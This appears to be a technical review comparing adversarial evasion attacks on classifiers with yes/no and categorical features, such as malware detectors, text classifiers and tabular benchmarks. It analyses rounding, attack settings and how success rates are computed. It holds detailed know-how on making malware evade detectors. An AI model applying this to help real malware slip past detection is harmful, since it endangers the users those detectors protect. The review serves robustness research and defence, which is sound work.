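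DeepFool instead fails because it moves only the first feature more than halfway. The sixth feature reaches 0.45, and rounding it back to 0 raises the score by about 1.1 points, which undoes part of the drop the attack needed. The classifier flags the rounded vector, which has a score of 1.

For Carlini-Wagner and elastic net, small differences in the settings decide whether the attack succeeds after rounding. With κ = 0.5, Carlini-Wagner has to bring the score down to −0.5, which pushes the sixth feature just past one half, and rounding then gives the two-flip minimum. Elastic net leaves the sixth feature at 0.496 when β = 1, so the rounded attack fails, and at 0.503 when β = 1.3, so it succeeds. JSMA with θ = 1 avoids the problem because it produces only zeros and ones.

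Randomized rounding treats each fraction as a probability, so 0.6 becomes 1 in 60% of draws. Applied to the sign step at ε = 0.4, it flips each feature with probability 0.4. About 52% of the resulting vectors evade the classifier, and these evading vectors have 3.2 changed features on average. The rate is close to half because, in a linear model, the average score over all random roundings equals the score of the fractional point, which here is just below 0. Ten draws would almost always include at least one that evades.

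### Rounding in order of priority

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, proposed a method that uses the size of each move and checks the classifier as it goes:

1. Compute how far the attack moved each feature, and drop the features that moved less than a small threshold.
2. Sort the remaining features from the largest move to the smallest.
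3. Starting from the original vector, flip the first feature on the list in the direction the attack moved it.
4. Run the classifier. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise flip the next feature.

DeepFool's largest moves in the six-feature example are 0.53 for feature 1 and 0.45 for feature 6. Flipping feature 1 brings the score to 1, and then flipping feature 6 brings it to −1.5. The fractional point that failed under ordinary rounding now gives a successful attack with the fewest possible flips.

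In a linear classifier, this method always succeeds if the fractional attack did and the threshold is zero, because completing a helpful move can only lower the score further. It works less well when move sizes carry no information. After a sign step at ε = 0.4, all six moves are the same size, so their order is arbitrary and the method needs two to four flips, depending on which features come first. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi write that their ranking also considers each feature's importance to the classifier, but their printed algorithm sorts only by move size.

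They tested the method on Android apps, each described by 10,000 yes/no features, with no limit on how many the attack could flip. The table gives the success rates for Carlini-Wagner and for σ-zero, an attack that minimises a smooth approximation of ℓ0. "Next best" is the better of deterministic and randomized rounding.

| Classifier | Carlini-Wagner, priority | Carlini-Wagner, next best | σ-zero, priority | σ-zero, next best |
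|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100% | 49.45% | 100% | 94.88% |
| Trained on one attack (AT-rFGSM) | 68.36% | 26.10% | 85.95% | 78.64% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 65.37% | 37.18% | 92.56% | 81.31% |
| Trained on attacks, with a second detector (PAD-SMA) | 36.82% | 8.25% | 79.64% | 69.91% |

With ordinary rounding, Carlini-Wagner appears to fail on half the apps, even though the plain network has no defence. The rounding causes this low rate because Carlini-Wagner spreads its change over many small fractions and stops near the boundary, as in the six-feature example, while σ-zero already concentrates its change on a few features. Even with priority rounding, Carlini-Wagner stays well behind an ℓ2 version of PGD, which reached 89.21% on the second classifier in the table. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute the gap to PGD going further past the boundary. Their new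 attack, σ-binary, applies priority rounding during the search instead of only at the end.

### Binary versions of FGSM and bit-wise ascent

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts gradient attacks to yes/no features in four ways. Each Windows program in its data is described by 22,761 of these features, one for each system function the program might call. The attacks can add features but not remove them, which is meant to keep the program working.

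Two of the attacks repeat the FGSM step and round at the end. They take 50 steps of 0.02, so a feature can go from 0 to 1. The deterministic version, dFGSM, sets a feature to 1 if it ends above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a feature that starts at 0 needs at least 26 upward steps. The randomized version, rFGSM, draws a separate threshold for each feature. Both then restore any original feature that the steps lowered, and keep the result only if its loss is higher than that of the original vector. Because they restore features last, the attacks compute their later gradients at vectors with some original features partly removed, although the final vector must keep them all.

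The other two attacks move directly between vectors of zeros and ones and return the visited vector with the highest loss. At each step, bit gradient ascent (BGA) flips every feature whose helpful derivative is at least ‖∇L‖₂/√m, where m is the number of features. If all the derivatives had the same magnitude, that magnitude would equal the threshold. Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) flips only the feature with the largest helpful derivative at each step.

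If features can only be added, the attacks on the six-feature example can use only features 4, 5 and 6. Both FGSM versions add all three and succeed with a score of −0.4. BGA's threshold corresponds to a weight of 1.94, so BGA adds only feature 6 and stops at a score of 1.5. The threshold is this high partly because its calculation includes the gradients of features 1 to 3, even though the attack can't remove those features.

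BCA, as printed, does worse. It selects feature 1 because removing it would raise the loss most, but removals aren't allowed, so the feature is then restored. The gradient hasn't changed, so BCA selects feature 1 again at every later step and never adds anything. If it skipped features it isn't allowed to remove, it would add 6, 5 and 4 and succeed.

This may help explain BCA's low success rate in the experiment. The undefended network missed 8.1% of malicious programs before any attack, 99.7% after dFGSM, rFGSM or BGA, and only 41.7% after BCA. The older method of Grosse and colleagues also adds one feature at a time and reached 99.7%, so adding features one by one does not by itself explain BCA's result. BCA's 50 steps can add at most 50 features. Al-Dujaili and colleagues don't report how many features the other attacks added, and the two FGSM versions could add thousands, so we can infer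 little from the 99.7% about how few additions would be enough.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) also found that the repeated versions of FGSM were the most effective attacks, and that the choice of rounding "matters little". This is compatible with the large effect of rounding that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured for Carlini-Wagner, because rounding matters most for attacks that keep the change small. When a sign attack can move each feature by a total of 1, most features that keep moving in the same direction end near 0 or 1, so any rounding rule gives nearly the same vector.

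### Greedy and Gumbel attacks on categories

Categorical features need a different repair because exactly one of their one-hot columns must be 1. Rounding (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) column by column gives (0, 0, 0), which is not a valid category. Setting the largest column to 1 and the others to 0 always gives a valid category, but it restores the original category unless another column has become larger than the original one.

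He et al. measured how often attacks change categorical columns. On the census dataset Adult, eight categorical features become 99 columns. Some attacks changed at most 1% of the categorical columns but 72–99% of the numerical features. PGD changed about half of the categorical columns. Switching a feature to another valid value changes exactly two columns, so two valid records can differ in at most 16 of the 99, and a record with half of them changed can't be valid.

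Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, avoided fractions in the final result by choosing whole replacements. They worked with text, treating each word or character as a categorical feature. Greedy Attack has two stages:

1. Blank out each feature in turn, and record how likely the classifier then is to change its answer. Select the k features with the highest values.
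2. For each selected feature, try every permitted replacement and keep the one most likely to cause an error.

The attack doesn't use a gradient. For d features and a dictionary of W replacements, it runs the classifier about d + kW times.

Gumbel Attack replaces these trials with two neural networks trained in advance. One assigns a probability to each position in the text, and the other assigns probabilities to the replacements. Training them requires a gradient, but drawing a category at random has none. The Gumbel-softmax method gets around this. It adds random noise gⱼ to the logarithm of each probability pⱼ and applies a softmax with a "temperature" τ:

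cⱼ = exp((ln pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₗ exp((ln pₗ + gₗ)/τ)

With Gumbel noise, category j gets the largest entry with probability exactly pⱼ. Suppose the probabilities for rented, owned and free housing are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the noise is (0.2, 1.5, −0.3). At τ = 0.5 the result is about (0.23, 0.77, 0.00), and at τ = 0.1 it is almost exactly (0, 1, 0). The output approaches a valid one-hot vector as τ falls, but it still changes smoothly with the probabilities, so training can adjust them. The attack then uses the most probable positions and replacements, which are always valid.

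Changing two words in film reviews averaging 326 words reduced a classifier's accuracy by 75% with Greedy Attack and by 25% with Gumbel Attack. On a character-based news classifier, Greedy Attack reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing with five changed characters, while Gumbel Attack reduced it by 46% with ten. Unlike Greedy Attack, Gumbel Attack requires the number of changes to be set before training. In the journal version of the paper, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) restricted Greedy Attack to replacements with similar meanings, as measured by a standard set of word vectors. It then needed an average of 2.12 changed words per review, compared with 9.2 for a method that used gradients to choose both the words and their replacements.

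Words with similar vectors can have different meanings. One successful attack in the journal version's appendix changes the description of a cast from "fantastic" to "unconvincing", which makes the review less positive for a human reader too. People classified 89.0% of the original reviews correctly and 84.4% of those altered by Greedy Attack.

### Optimising a distribution over categories

Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, use the same Gumbel-softmax method without training a separate network. Their attack, PCAA, gives every feature of a single input its own probability distribution πᵢ over the permitted categories. It then adjusts these distributions so that vectors drawn from them have a high loss but few changed features:

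maximise E[L(x′, y)] − λ · max(0, Σᵢ −ln πᵢ(xᵢ) − ζ)

Here πᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that feature i keeps its original category, ζ is an allowance for changes, and λ weights the penalty for exceeding that allowance. In each iteration, PCAA draws several nearly one-hot vectors, averages their gradients and updates the distributions. At the end, it draws actual categories from them.

The penalty replaces the number of changed features, which has no useful gradient. When changes are unlikely, the penalty sum is close to the expected number of changes. A feature with a 1% chance of changing adds about 0.01 to both, but one with a 99% chance adds 4.6 to the sum and only 0.99 to the expected number. A change that is certain would make the sum infinite, so PCAA has to leave some chance that each feature stays the same. Xu and colleagues therefore try several values of ζ, draw 100 vectors for each,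 and count a success if any vector fools the classifier without exceeding the limit on changed features.

They compared PCAA with two searches that rank the features and then choose replacements greedily. One ranks features by trying changes and measuring the loss, and the other ranks them by gradient. The intrusion records have 20 features with 1,103 possible values each, and the gene sequences have 60 features with 5 values each. The success rates below are for at most one and at most five changed features.

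| Method | Intrusion, 1 | Intrusion, 5 | News text, 1 | News text, 5 | Genes, 1 | Genes, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by trial | 66.1% | 91.2% | 41.2% | 86.6% | 72.1% | 83.7% |
| Ranking by gradient | 41.5% | 82.4% | 32.4% | 72.3% | 61.7% | 80.5% |
| PCAA | 67.6% | 96.6% | 46.3% | 90.2% | 72.1% | 92.9% |

PCAA's advantage is clearest at five changes. Its lead at one change on the news text is surprising, because no attack could beat a search that checked whether each possible single change produced a new label. The trial-based search evidently misses some changes that work, so its results are a lower limit on what trials can achieve.

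### Searching the features with the largest gradients

*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the gradient only to narrow the search. Its attack, FEAT, temporarily lets the 0/1 indicator of each category take fractional values and computes the classifier's gradient with respect to them. It keeps the L features with the largest gradients and tests changes to those features on the classifier.

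FEAT chooses which feature to change next using a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each feature's score is the average gain from changing it so far, plus a bonus for features tried less often. The gain depends on how far the highest output for a wrong class rises relative to the output for the true class. After a number of rounds equal to about a third of the allowed changes, FEAT recomputes the gradients and selects a new set of features.

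FEAT succeeded on 92% of the intrusion records with at most five changes. It succeeded on 91% of Windows malware vectors with at most 14 changes among 5,000 yes/no features. With at most six changes, it succeeded on 97% of restaurant and shop reviews and 94% of health records. The intrusion result isn't directly comparable with PCAA's 96.6%, because the two papers trained and tested their classifiers separately.

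To help isolate the gradient's contribution, Bao and colleagues also ran a version that picks candidate features at random. Its success rate was 74% on the intrusion records, 87% on the malware, 90% on the reviews and 94% on the health records. Gradient ranking therefore helped a lot on the intrusion records, modestly on the malware and reviews, and not at all on the health records.

### When a flip works only together with another

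All of these methods except Greedy Attack assume that the gradient indicates what a full flip or swap will do, which is certain only for a linear classifier. The single-feature results in the table above test this assumption on neural networks. Ranking features by gradient found 63% as many successes as ranking them by trial on the intrusion records, 79% on the news text and 86% on the gene sequences. The gradient is informative in all three cases, but it often points to the wrong feature.

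Bao and colleagues support the premise with a theorem that limits how much a set of changes can alter the classifier's output. With g for the gradient of the features involved, the change is at most the larger of

‖g‖₂² / (2m) and ‖g‖₂ + Mζ/2

where m and M describe the classifier's local behaviour and ζ limits the number of changes. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a feature with a large gradient may still have little effect. When the gradient is zero, the limit is Mζ/2 rather than zero, so a change that the gradient ranks last can still have a large effect.

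A small classifier shows how this can happen. It has six yes/no features, all currently 0, and flags an input when the score is above 0:

s(x) = 4 − 10 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) − 0.2 · (x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆)

Flipping feature 1 or feature 2 alone has no effect, but flipping both lowers the score from 4 to −1. Flipping any one of the other four features lowers the score by 0.2, and flipping all four leaves it at 3.2. Evasion therefore requires flipping both feature 1 and feature 2.

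Features 1 and 2 both have a gradient of zero, so gradient ranking puts them last. With two flips allowed, it picks two of the weak features and ends at a score of 3.6. DeepFool moves each weak feature from 0 to 5, and clipping them to 1 brings the score back to 3.2. Priority rounding can't fix this, because DeepFool never moved features 1 and 2. A binary FGSM attack also flips only the weak features.

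Ranking features by trial also fails when evasion requires two changes that work only in combination, because it tests one change at a time. It does handle the earlier example of a seventh feature with a zero gradient, since flipping that feature alone is enough for evasion.

The sign attacks behave differently if the gradient is tiny instead of exactly zero. Replacing max(0, z) with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(10z))/10 gives features 1 and 2 gradients of about −0.000003 each and barely changes the score of any valid vector. A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so with ε above 0.5 and rounding it flips all six features and succeeds with a score of about −1.8. Gradient ranking still picks the weak features first. A dense attack can therefore evade a classifier when a sparse attack fails, but it makes many unnecessary changes.

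Attacks that optimise a distribution can find the pair another way. If features 1 and 2 flip independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, together they lower the expected score by 5p₁p₂. Raising p₁ therefore lowers it at a rate of 5p₂, compared with 0.2 for a weak feature. In a record with 20 features and two expected changes, each probability might start at 0.1, which gives a rate of 0.5, well above 0.2. With 10,000 features and ten expected changes, each would start at 0.001, which gives a rate of 0.005, far below 0.2. This approach is therefore more promising for short categorical records than for long malware vectors.

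*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) proves that, for some text classifiers and under a simplifying assumption, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of the attack's objective. The proof requires diminishing returns, meaning that a change never helps more after other changes than before them. Features 1 and 2 violate this condition, because flipping feature 2 achieves nothing until feature 1 has flipped.

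Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that such combinations matter in practice. The experiments compared two searches that ranked features by trial. One then chose replacements greedily, and the other tried all combinations of replacements for the selected features. With two changes allowed, trying all combinations raised the success rate from 71.3% to 81.2% on the intrusion records, from 60.7% to 67.4% on the news text and from 74.4% to 79.0% on the gene sequences. However, this quickly becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 literature review, describes hybrid attacks as a compromise that runs a gradient method first and switches to a search when that method fails.

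## Eight attacks compared on 23 program-graph features

In 2019, Abusnaina and colleagues ran all eight attacks from the second section on one classifier and reported the misclassification rate, the number of changed features and the computing time in one table. The classifier uses statistics about each program's structure to separate malicious from harmless programs for Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as sensors and voice assistants.

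### From a program to 23 numbers

A control flow graph shows the paths that execution can take through a program. Each node is a block of instructions that always run in order, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. For example, one small program in the paper has a single if-branch. Its first block leads either to an optional block or straight to the last block, and the optional block also leads to the last block. The graph therefore has three nodes and three edges.

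| Feature group | What it describes | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | how many shortest routes between other blocks pass through a block | 5 |
| Closeness centrality | how near a block is to the others | 5 |
| Degree centrality | how many edges touch a block | 5 |
| Shortest paths | number of steps between two blocks | 5 |
| Density | edges as a share of all possible edges | 1 |
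| Edges | total number | 1 |
| Nodes | total number | 1 |

Each group of five consists of the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation over the whole graph. The small program has three of its six possible edges, so its density is 0.5.

The 2,281 malicious programs came from an earlier comparison of IoT and Android malware. The 276 benign ones are Linux programs that Abusnaina and colleagues extracted from the firmware of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. A classifier that labeled every program malicious would be right on 89.2% of this dataset.

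The classifier is a convolutional neural network with four convolutional layers, each of which slides filters three entries wide along the list of 23 features. Such filters suit images because neighbouring pixels are related. These features are graph statistics listed in an arbitrary order, so the design has no obvious advantage here.

The network reached 97.13% accuracy, with a reported false negative rate of 11.26% and a false positive rate of 1.55%. The 11.26% seems to be the share of benign programs that the network flagged as malware. A false negative rate would usually be the share of malware missed, but most of the programs are malicious, so missing 11.26% of the malware would lower the accuracy to about 90%. The reported figures fit a test set in which the network misclassified 8 of 71 benign programs and 7 of 451 malicious ones. Abusnaina and colleagues attribute the higher rate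 to the small number of benign programs.

### Settings and results

All the attacks came from CleverHans, a Python library, and each ran with one group of settings.

| Attack | Distance | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ2, minimised | 200 iterations, learning rate 0.1 |
| DeepFool | ℓ2, minimised | 100 iterations, overshoot 0.02 |
| Elastic net | ℓ1 and ℓ2, minimised | 250 iterations, learning rate 0.1 |
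| FGSM | ℓ∞, bounded | ε = 0.3, 1 step |
| MIM | ℓ∞, bounded | ε = 0.3, 10 steps |
| PGD | ℓ∞, bounded | ε = 0.3, 40 steps |
| VAM | ℓ2, bounded | ε = 0.3, 40 iterations |
| JSMA | ℓ0, capped | θ = 0.3, γ = 0.6 |

The values for FGSM, MIM and PGD are the defaults in CleverHans, which suggests that nobody tuned them for this data. A change of 0.3 could be large or small depending on how the features were scaled, and Abusnaina and colleagues don't report the scaling. In their report on the library, Papernot and colleagues ask users to describe their preprocessing so that others can compare the results.

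The smallest program's graph has 1 node and the largest has 455. If the node count was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 would be about 136 nodes, more than twice the median of 64 for malicious programs.

The results below are in order of the number of features changed. The times are per program, on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

| Attack | Misclassification rate | Average features changed | Share of 23 | Time (ms) |
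|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.80% | 4.00 | 17.4% | 0.78 |
| Elastic net | 100% | 5.42 | 23.6% | 114.18 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 12.60 | 54.8% | 25.30 |
| DeepFool | 86.39% | 14.90 | 64.8% | 2.56 |
| VAM | 28.80% | 16.64 | 72.3% | 16.58 |
| MIM | 100% | 20.60 | 89.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD | 100% | 22.56 | 98.1% | 2.40 |
| FGSM | 25.84% | 23 | 100% | 0.37 |

The four rates below 100% match 506, 438, 146 and 131 successes out of 507. The network also classified 507 programs correctly before the attacks, if the test set had 522 programs as the error rates imply. Abusnaina and colleagues therefore seem to have attacked only programs that the network already classified correctly. The table counts both malicious programs that passed as benign and benign programs that the network flagged as malicious after the attack.

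Abusnaina and colleagues released a two-page version in February 2019 with the same figures for six of the attacks. It leaves out FGSM and VAM, the two that mostly failed.

### FGSM, MIM and PGD

FGSM changed all 23 features, which the sign function in its update is enough to explain. Abusnaina and colleagues instead blame a local minimum that FGSM's search cannot escape, which they say both lowers the success rate and increases the number of changed features, but FGSM takes a single step and doesn't search.

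The average of exactly 23 also suggests that the FGSM results were not clipped to a valid range. CleverHans clips results only if the user sets a range. The smallest betweenness in a graph is normally 0, because the last block of a program lies on no route between two other blocks. Clipping would have prevented FGSM from lowering this feature, so it would probably have stayed the same for some programs, and the average would have been below 23. Without clipping, the attack can return a negative betweenness, which no graph can have.

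FGSM's low success rate of 25.84% is more surprising, because MIM and PGD had the same ε and fooled the network every time. A successful change therefore existed within FGSM's limit for every program. JSMA's changes should also fall within that limit, since it moved each selected feature by at most 0.3. It succeeded on 99.80% of programs by changing about four features, while FGSM changed all 23.

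This could not happen with a linear classifier, because a sign step is the best possible attack on one within an ℓ∞ budget. The network's gradient must therefore vary a lot over a distance of 0.3, so that many of FGSM's 23 feature changes did not help the attack or even worked against it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly found that FGSM failed on some images even with a very large ε.

MIM and PGD also take sign steps, but they change slightly fewer than 23 features on average, 20.60 for MIM and 22.56 for PGD. MIM probably leaves some features unchanged because it starts at the original vector and moves in equal steps, of 0.06 by default. If the gradient for a feature changes sign halfway through, the feature can go up five times and down five times and end where it began. PGD starts from a random point by default, so its steps rarely bring a feature back to exactly its original value,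 which would explain its higher average.

### VAM's smaller budget

VAM and FGSM both use ε = 0.3, but ε limits a different quantity in each. In FGSM it limits the change to each feature, so a full step over 23 features has an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √23, or about 1.44. In the CleverHans version of VAM, ε is the ℓ2 length of the whole change, so VAM's step was about a fifth as long as a full FGSM step. The library's default ε for VAM is 2.0. In the six-feature example, an ℓ2 step of 0.3 lowers the score from 4 to 2.58 at best, while a sign step of 0.3 per feature lowers it to 0.88.

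VAM may also have moved in the wrong direction, away from the boundary, about half the time. A very small step away from the boundary changes the output probabilities about as much as a step towards it, and the library's code starts from a random direction that largely determines which way VAM moves. Abusnaina and colleagues describe VAM as an iterative method inspired by FGSM and credit this for its slightly higher success rate. VAM had a much smaller budget than FGSM, so the comparison mainly shows how poorly FGSM did.

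VAM's average of 16.64 features changed looks low, because an ℓ2 attack should change nearly every feature a little. Some of the changes were probably too small to count, since a change of length 0.3 spread evenly over 23 features moves each by only about 0.06.

### Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool

Carlini-Wagner's average of 12.60 changed features also suggests that very small changes were not counted. Its tanh substitution hardly ever returns a feature to exactly its original value, so counting every difference would give an average close to 23. Abusnaina and colleagues don't give a threshold for counting a change, and the choice of threshold could alter this average considerably.

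DeepFool also minimises ℓ2, but its average is higher, at 14.90. It stops as soon as the label changes, whereas Carlini-Wagner keeps reducing the distance, which would push more features below any such threshold. Clipping may lower both averages, because CleverHans keeps feature values between 0 and 1 by default in these two attacks, so a feature already at 0 cannot fall.

DeepFool has no budget, so a budget can't explain why it failed on 69 of the 507 programs. Abusnaina and colleagues don't explain these failures, but judging by the code, a likely cause is how the attack handles feature limits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that DeepFool computes each step as if features had no limits and clips the result afterwards. The CleverHans version also keeps a running total of the unclipped steps, so if one step takes a feature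 far beyond its limit, the feature stays at that limit until later steps cancel the whole excess.

For example, the score of the classifier with an interacting pair in the previous section stays at 3.2 however many iterations DeepFool runs. In a real network, DeepFool could also reach its limit of 100 iterations without changing the label. It also has no restarts, so a bad first step can make the whole attempt fail.

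The overshoot poses a smaller risk. After checking the label, the code multiplies the total change by 1.02 and returns the result without checking again. If the network's decision boundary is strongly curved, this multiplication could occasionally restore the original label.

### Elastic net and JSMA

Elastic net succeeded as often as Carlini-Wagner and changed fewer than half as many features. The ℓ1 penalty probably explains the difference, but the reported settings omit its weight, β. The default in CleverHans is 0.001. A larger β could have brought the average number of features changed below 5.42, but it might have made the remaining changes larger.

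JSMA changed exactly 4.00 features on average, probably because of how the CleverHans library selects them. The library raises two features in each round and doesn't use either again, so the number of changed features is always even, unlike in a version that can select the same feature twice. With 23 features and γ = 0.6, the code allows at most six rounds, or 12 features.

An average of 4.00 therefore suggests that nearly every program took two rounds. Equal numbers of programs with two and six changes would give the same average, but that is unlikely. Abusnaina and colleagues write that JSMA manipulated four features, including the numbers of nodes and edges, which fits two rounds. A program that needed only three changes would still count as four, so the average may be higher than the minimum number of changes needed.

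JSMA with a positive θ only raises features, yet it succeeded on 506 programs. If the test set was as described above, these must include both malicious and benign programs, so raising some of these features can change the network's classification in either direction.

### Limits of the comparison

All eight rows describe one network. *Analyzing, Comparing, and Detecting Emerging Malware* (Alasmary, Khormali and colleagues, 2019) reports 97.9% accuracy on graph features of IoT programs using a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A random forest has no useful gradient, so none of these attacks could run on it directly, and the table doesn't show how easy it would be to evade.

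The dataset is small, and only about 63 of the attacked programs would have been benign. All the benign programs came from OpenWrt, so the network may partly have learned to recognise OpenWrt software. Some of the malware was packed, meaning its code had been compressed or disguised, which changes a program's graph. Abusnaina and colleagues left unpacked malware for future work.

The ranking might change with different settings, since each attack was run with only one. He and colleagues later ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and an iterated version of FGSM on four models and eleven datasets, with seven budgets from 0.01 to 1. On the census and criminal-justice data, the sign attacks consistently succeeded more often than DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Carlini-Wagner, which never failed in the 2019 study, was typically the weakest, possibly because He and colleagues gave it only 10 optimisation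 steps for each value of c, compared with 200 in 2019.

The 23 features are also less discrete than a list of permissions or categories. The numbers of nodes and edges and the shortest and longest path lengths are counts, but most of the others are averages, ratios and standard deviations, which can be fractional. Abusnaina and colleagues don't describe rounding the counts. Their results therefore can't show how the attacks would compare on yes/no features, where rounding can undo a successful change.

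They did check whether each altered value was within the range found in real programs, but a record can pass this check and still be impossible. For example, an attack could raise the minimum closeness above the median while keeping both values in range, which cannot happen in a real graph. For JSMA, they write that adding nodes and edges could produce the changes but acknowledge that the altered program might not work, so they also tested a method that changes the graph itself. Members of the group later developed Soteria (2020), a system for detecting adversarial examples aimed at this type of classifier. *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (2025) includes Soteria in its survey of the field.

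## What a misclassification rate measures

In 2019, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled a malware detector on every program that Abusnaina and colleagues attacked. In TabAttackBench, published in November 2025, it was often the weakest attack, and on two datasets it changed none of the predictions of one of the models. The results differ partly because the attacks were run differently and partly because the researchers computed the rates differently.

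### Which inputs go in the denominator

Suppose a model classifies 67 of 100 records correctly, and an attack returns every record unchanged. The attack's success rate is 33% if it is calculated over all 100 records, but 0% if it is calculated over only the 67 that the model classified correctly.

Scholten (2026), in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, counts only inputs that the model originally classified correctly. Abusnaina and colleagues seem to have done the same. He and colleagues define an adversarial example as a changed version of a correctly classified input, but their formula for the success rate divides by all n test inputs:

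success rate = (1/n) · (number of inputs i for which some permitted x′ gets a label other than yᵢ)

The results confirm that the reported success rates include errors the model already made without an attack. On jm1, a software dataset, logistic regression has an accuracy of 80.75%, and Carlini-Wagner's success rate against it is 19.25%, the same as the model's error rate without an attack. On phoneme, a speech dataset, the accuracy is 70.95% and the success rate is 29.05%. In both cases, the attack moved the inputs an average distance of zero.

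If a is the accuracy without an attack and the attack never corrects an existing error, the rate R over all inputs and the rate S over correctly classified inputs are related by

R = (1 − a) + a · S, so S = (R − (1 − a)) / a

The correction can reverse a comparison between models. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a reported success rate of 35.45% against logistic regression on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, and 30.57% against a neural network called FT-Transformer on the census dataset Adult. The models' error rates without an attack are 33.46% and 20.10%. After correction, the success rates are about 3% and 13%, so the logistic regression model is the harder of the two to fool. For a single model, the correction keeps the attacks in the same order but widens the gaps between them.

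The correction is only approximate for some of the benchmark's results. Against an ordinary neural network on Adult, Carlini-Wagner's average distance also rounds to zero, yet its success rate is 24.12%, higher than the network's error rate of 16.63%. He and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Which errors count as a success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns one particular wrong label. If a classifier gives three classes the logits 5, 3 and 0, an untargeted attack has to close a gap of 2, but an attack targeting the third class has to close a gap of 5. JSMA's 97.1% success rate on digit images was for targeted attacks, which is a stricter test. With two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

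The misclassification rate still depends on the mix of classes. The error rates imply that Abusnaina and colleagues' 2019 test set contained 444 malicious programs and 63 benign ones. If so, an attack that fooled the network on every malicious program and no benign one would have scored 87.6%, close to DeepFool's 86.39%. The published table doesn't separate the classes, so DeepFool's failures could be spread evenly or fall mostly on benign programs. The rate on malicious programs matters most to an attacker trying to evade a malware detector.

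*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) avoids this mixing by scoring only one class. It reports the share of truly positive inputs that the model still labels positive after the attack. Errors the model makes without an attack also lower this share, so the paper includes a control in which the "attack" returns the original data.

Rounding can undo a success, as it did for the sign step at ε = 0.4 in the six-feature example, or create one. The classifier flags the vector (0.49, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.51), which scores about 1.2, but not the rounded vector (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1), which scores −1.5. A misclassification rate for discrete features should therefore be calculated from the rounded vectors.

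He et al. describe no rounding step. Their standard budgets, 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ2, are also too small for any valid change of category. Such a change moves two one-hot columns by 1 each, a distance of 1 in ℓ∞ and about 1.41 in ℓ2. Every success within these budgets must therefore come from numerical features, fractional categories or errors the model already made.

### TabAttackBench's design and results

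The benchmark covers eleven datasets, from 569 breast cancer records to a million physics records. Eight have only numerical features, and three (Adult, COMPAS and Electricity) also have categorical ones. He et al. rescaled the numerical features to between 0 and 1 and used 20% of each dataset for the attacks.

They trained four models on each dataset: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network (MLP), and two transformers, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, which use attention to combine information across features. All four had the same training settings on every dataset. Each model had to reach an accuracy of at least 60%, which would still allow a "success" rate of 40% with no attack.

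The five attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start. Random noise was the baseline. Its highest success rate was 65.87%, against a model with an error rate of 19.02%, so a success rate of 60% does not by itself show that an attack is good.

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner have no built-in budget, but He et al. report success rates for both at different values of ε. They apparently count an attack as successful only if the ℓ2 length of the change is at most ε. The table gives these rates as percentages of all inputs at the standard budgets.

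| Data and model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 16.60 | 99.97 | 99.97 | 99.97 | 83.34 | 19.99 |
| Adult, MLP | 16.63 | 29.85 | 29.06 | 29.85 | 41.41 | 24.12 |
| Adult, TabTransformer | 16.72 | 43.07 | 60.69 | 50.25 | 57.65 | 24.17 |
| Adult, FT-Transformer | 20.10 | 89.67 | 86.87 | 91.54 | 97.54 | 30.57 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 33.46 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.40 | 35.45 |
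| COMPAS, MLP | 32.62 | 84.14 | 93.03 | 84.14 | 99.40 | 42.45 |
| COMPAS, TabTransformer | 29.47 | 98.20 | 99.88 | 99.70 | 99.94 | 42.63 |
| COMPAS, FT-Transformer | 31.42 | 99.85 | 76.96 | 99.49 | 99.91 | 50.74 |

He et al. conclude from their success curves that the bounded attacks consistently did best on Adult and COMPAS. At the budgets in the table, the bounded attacks beat Carlini-Wagner on every model, but DeepFool had the highest rate in five of the eight rows. The bounded attacks look better on the curves because the curves plot every attack against the same ε. At ε = 0.3, a sign attack can change each of Adult's 105 columns by up to 0.3, which gives a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 3.1, while DeepFool's whole change must have an ℓ2 length of no more than 0.3.

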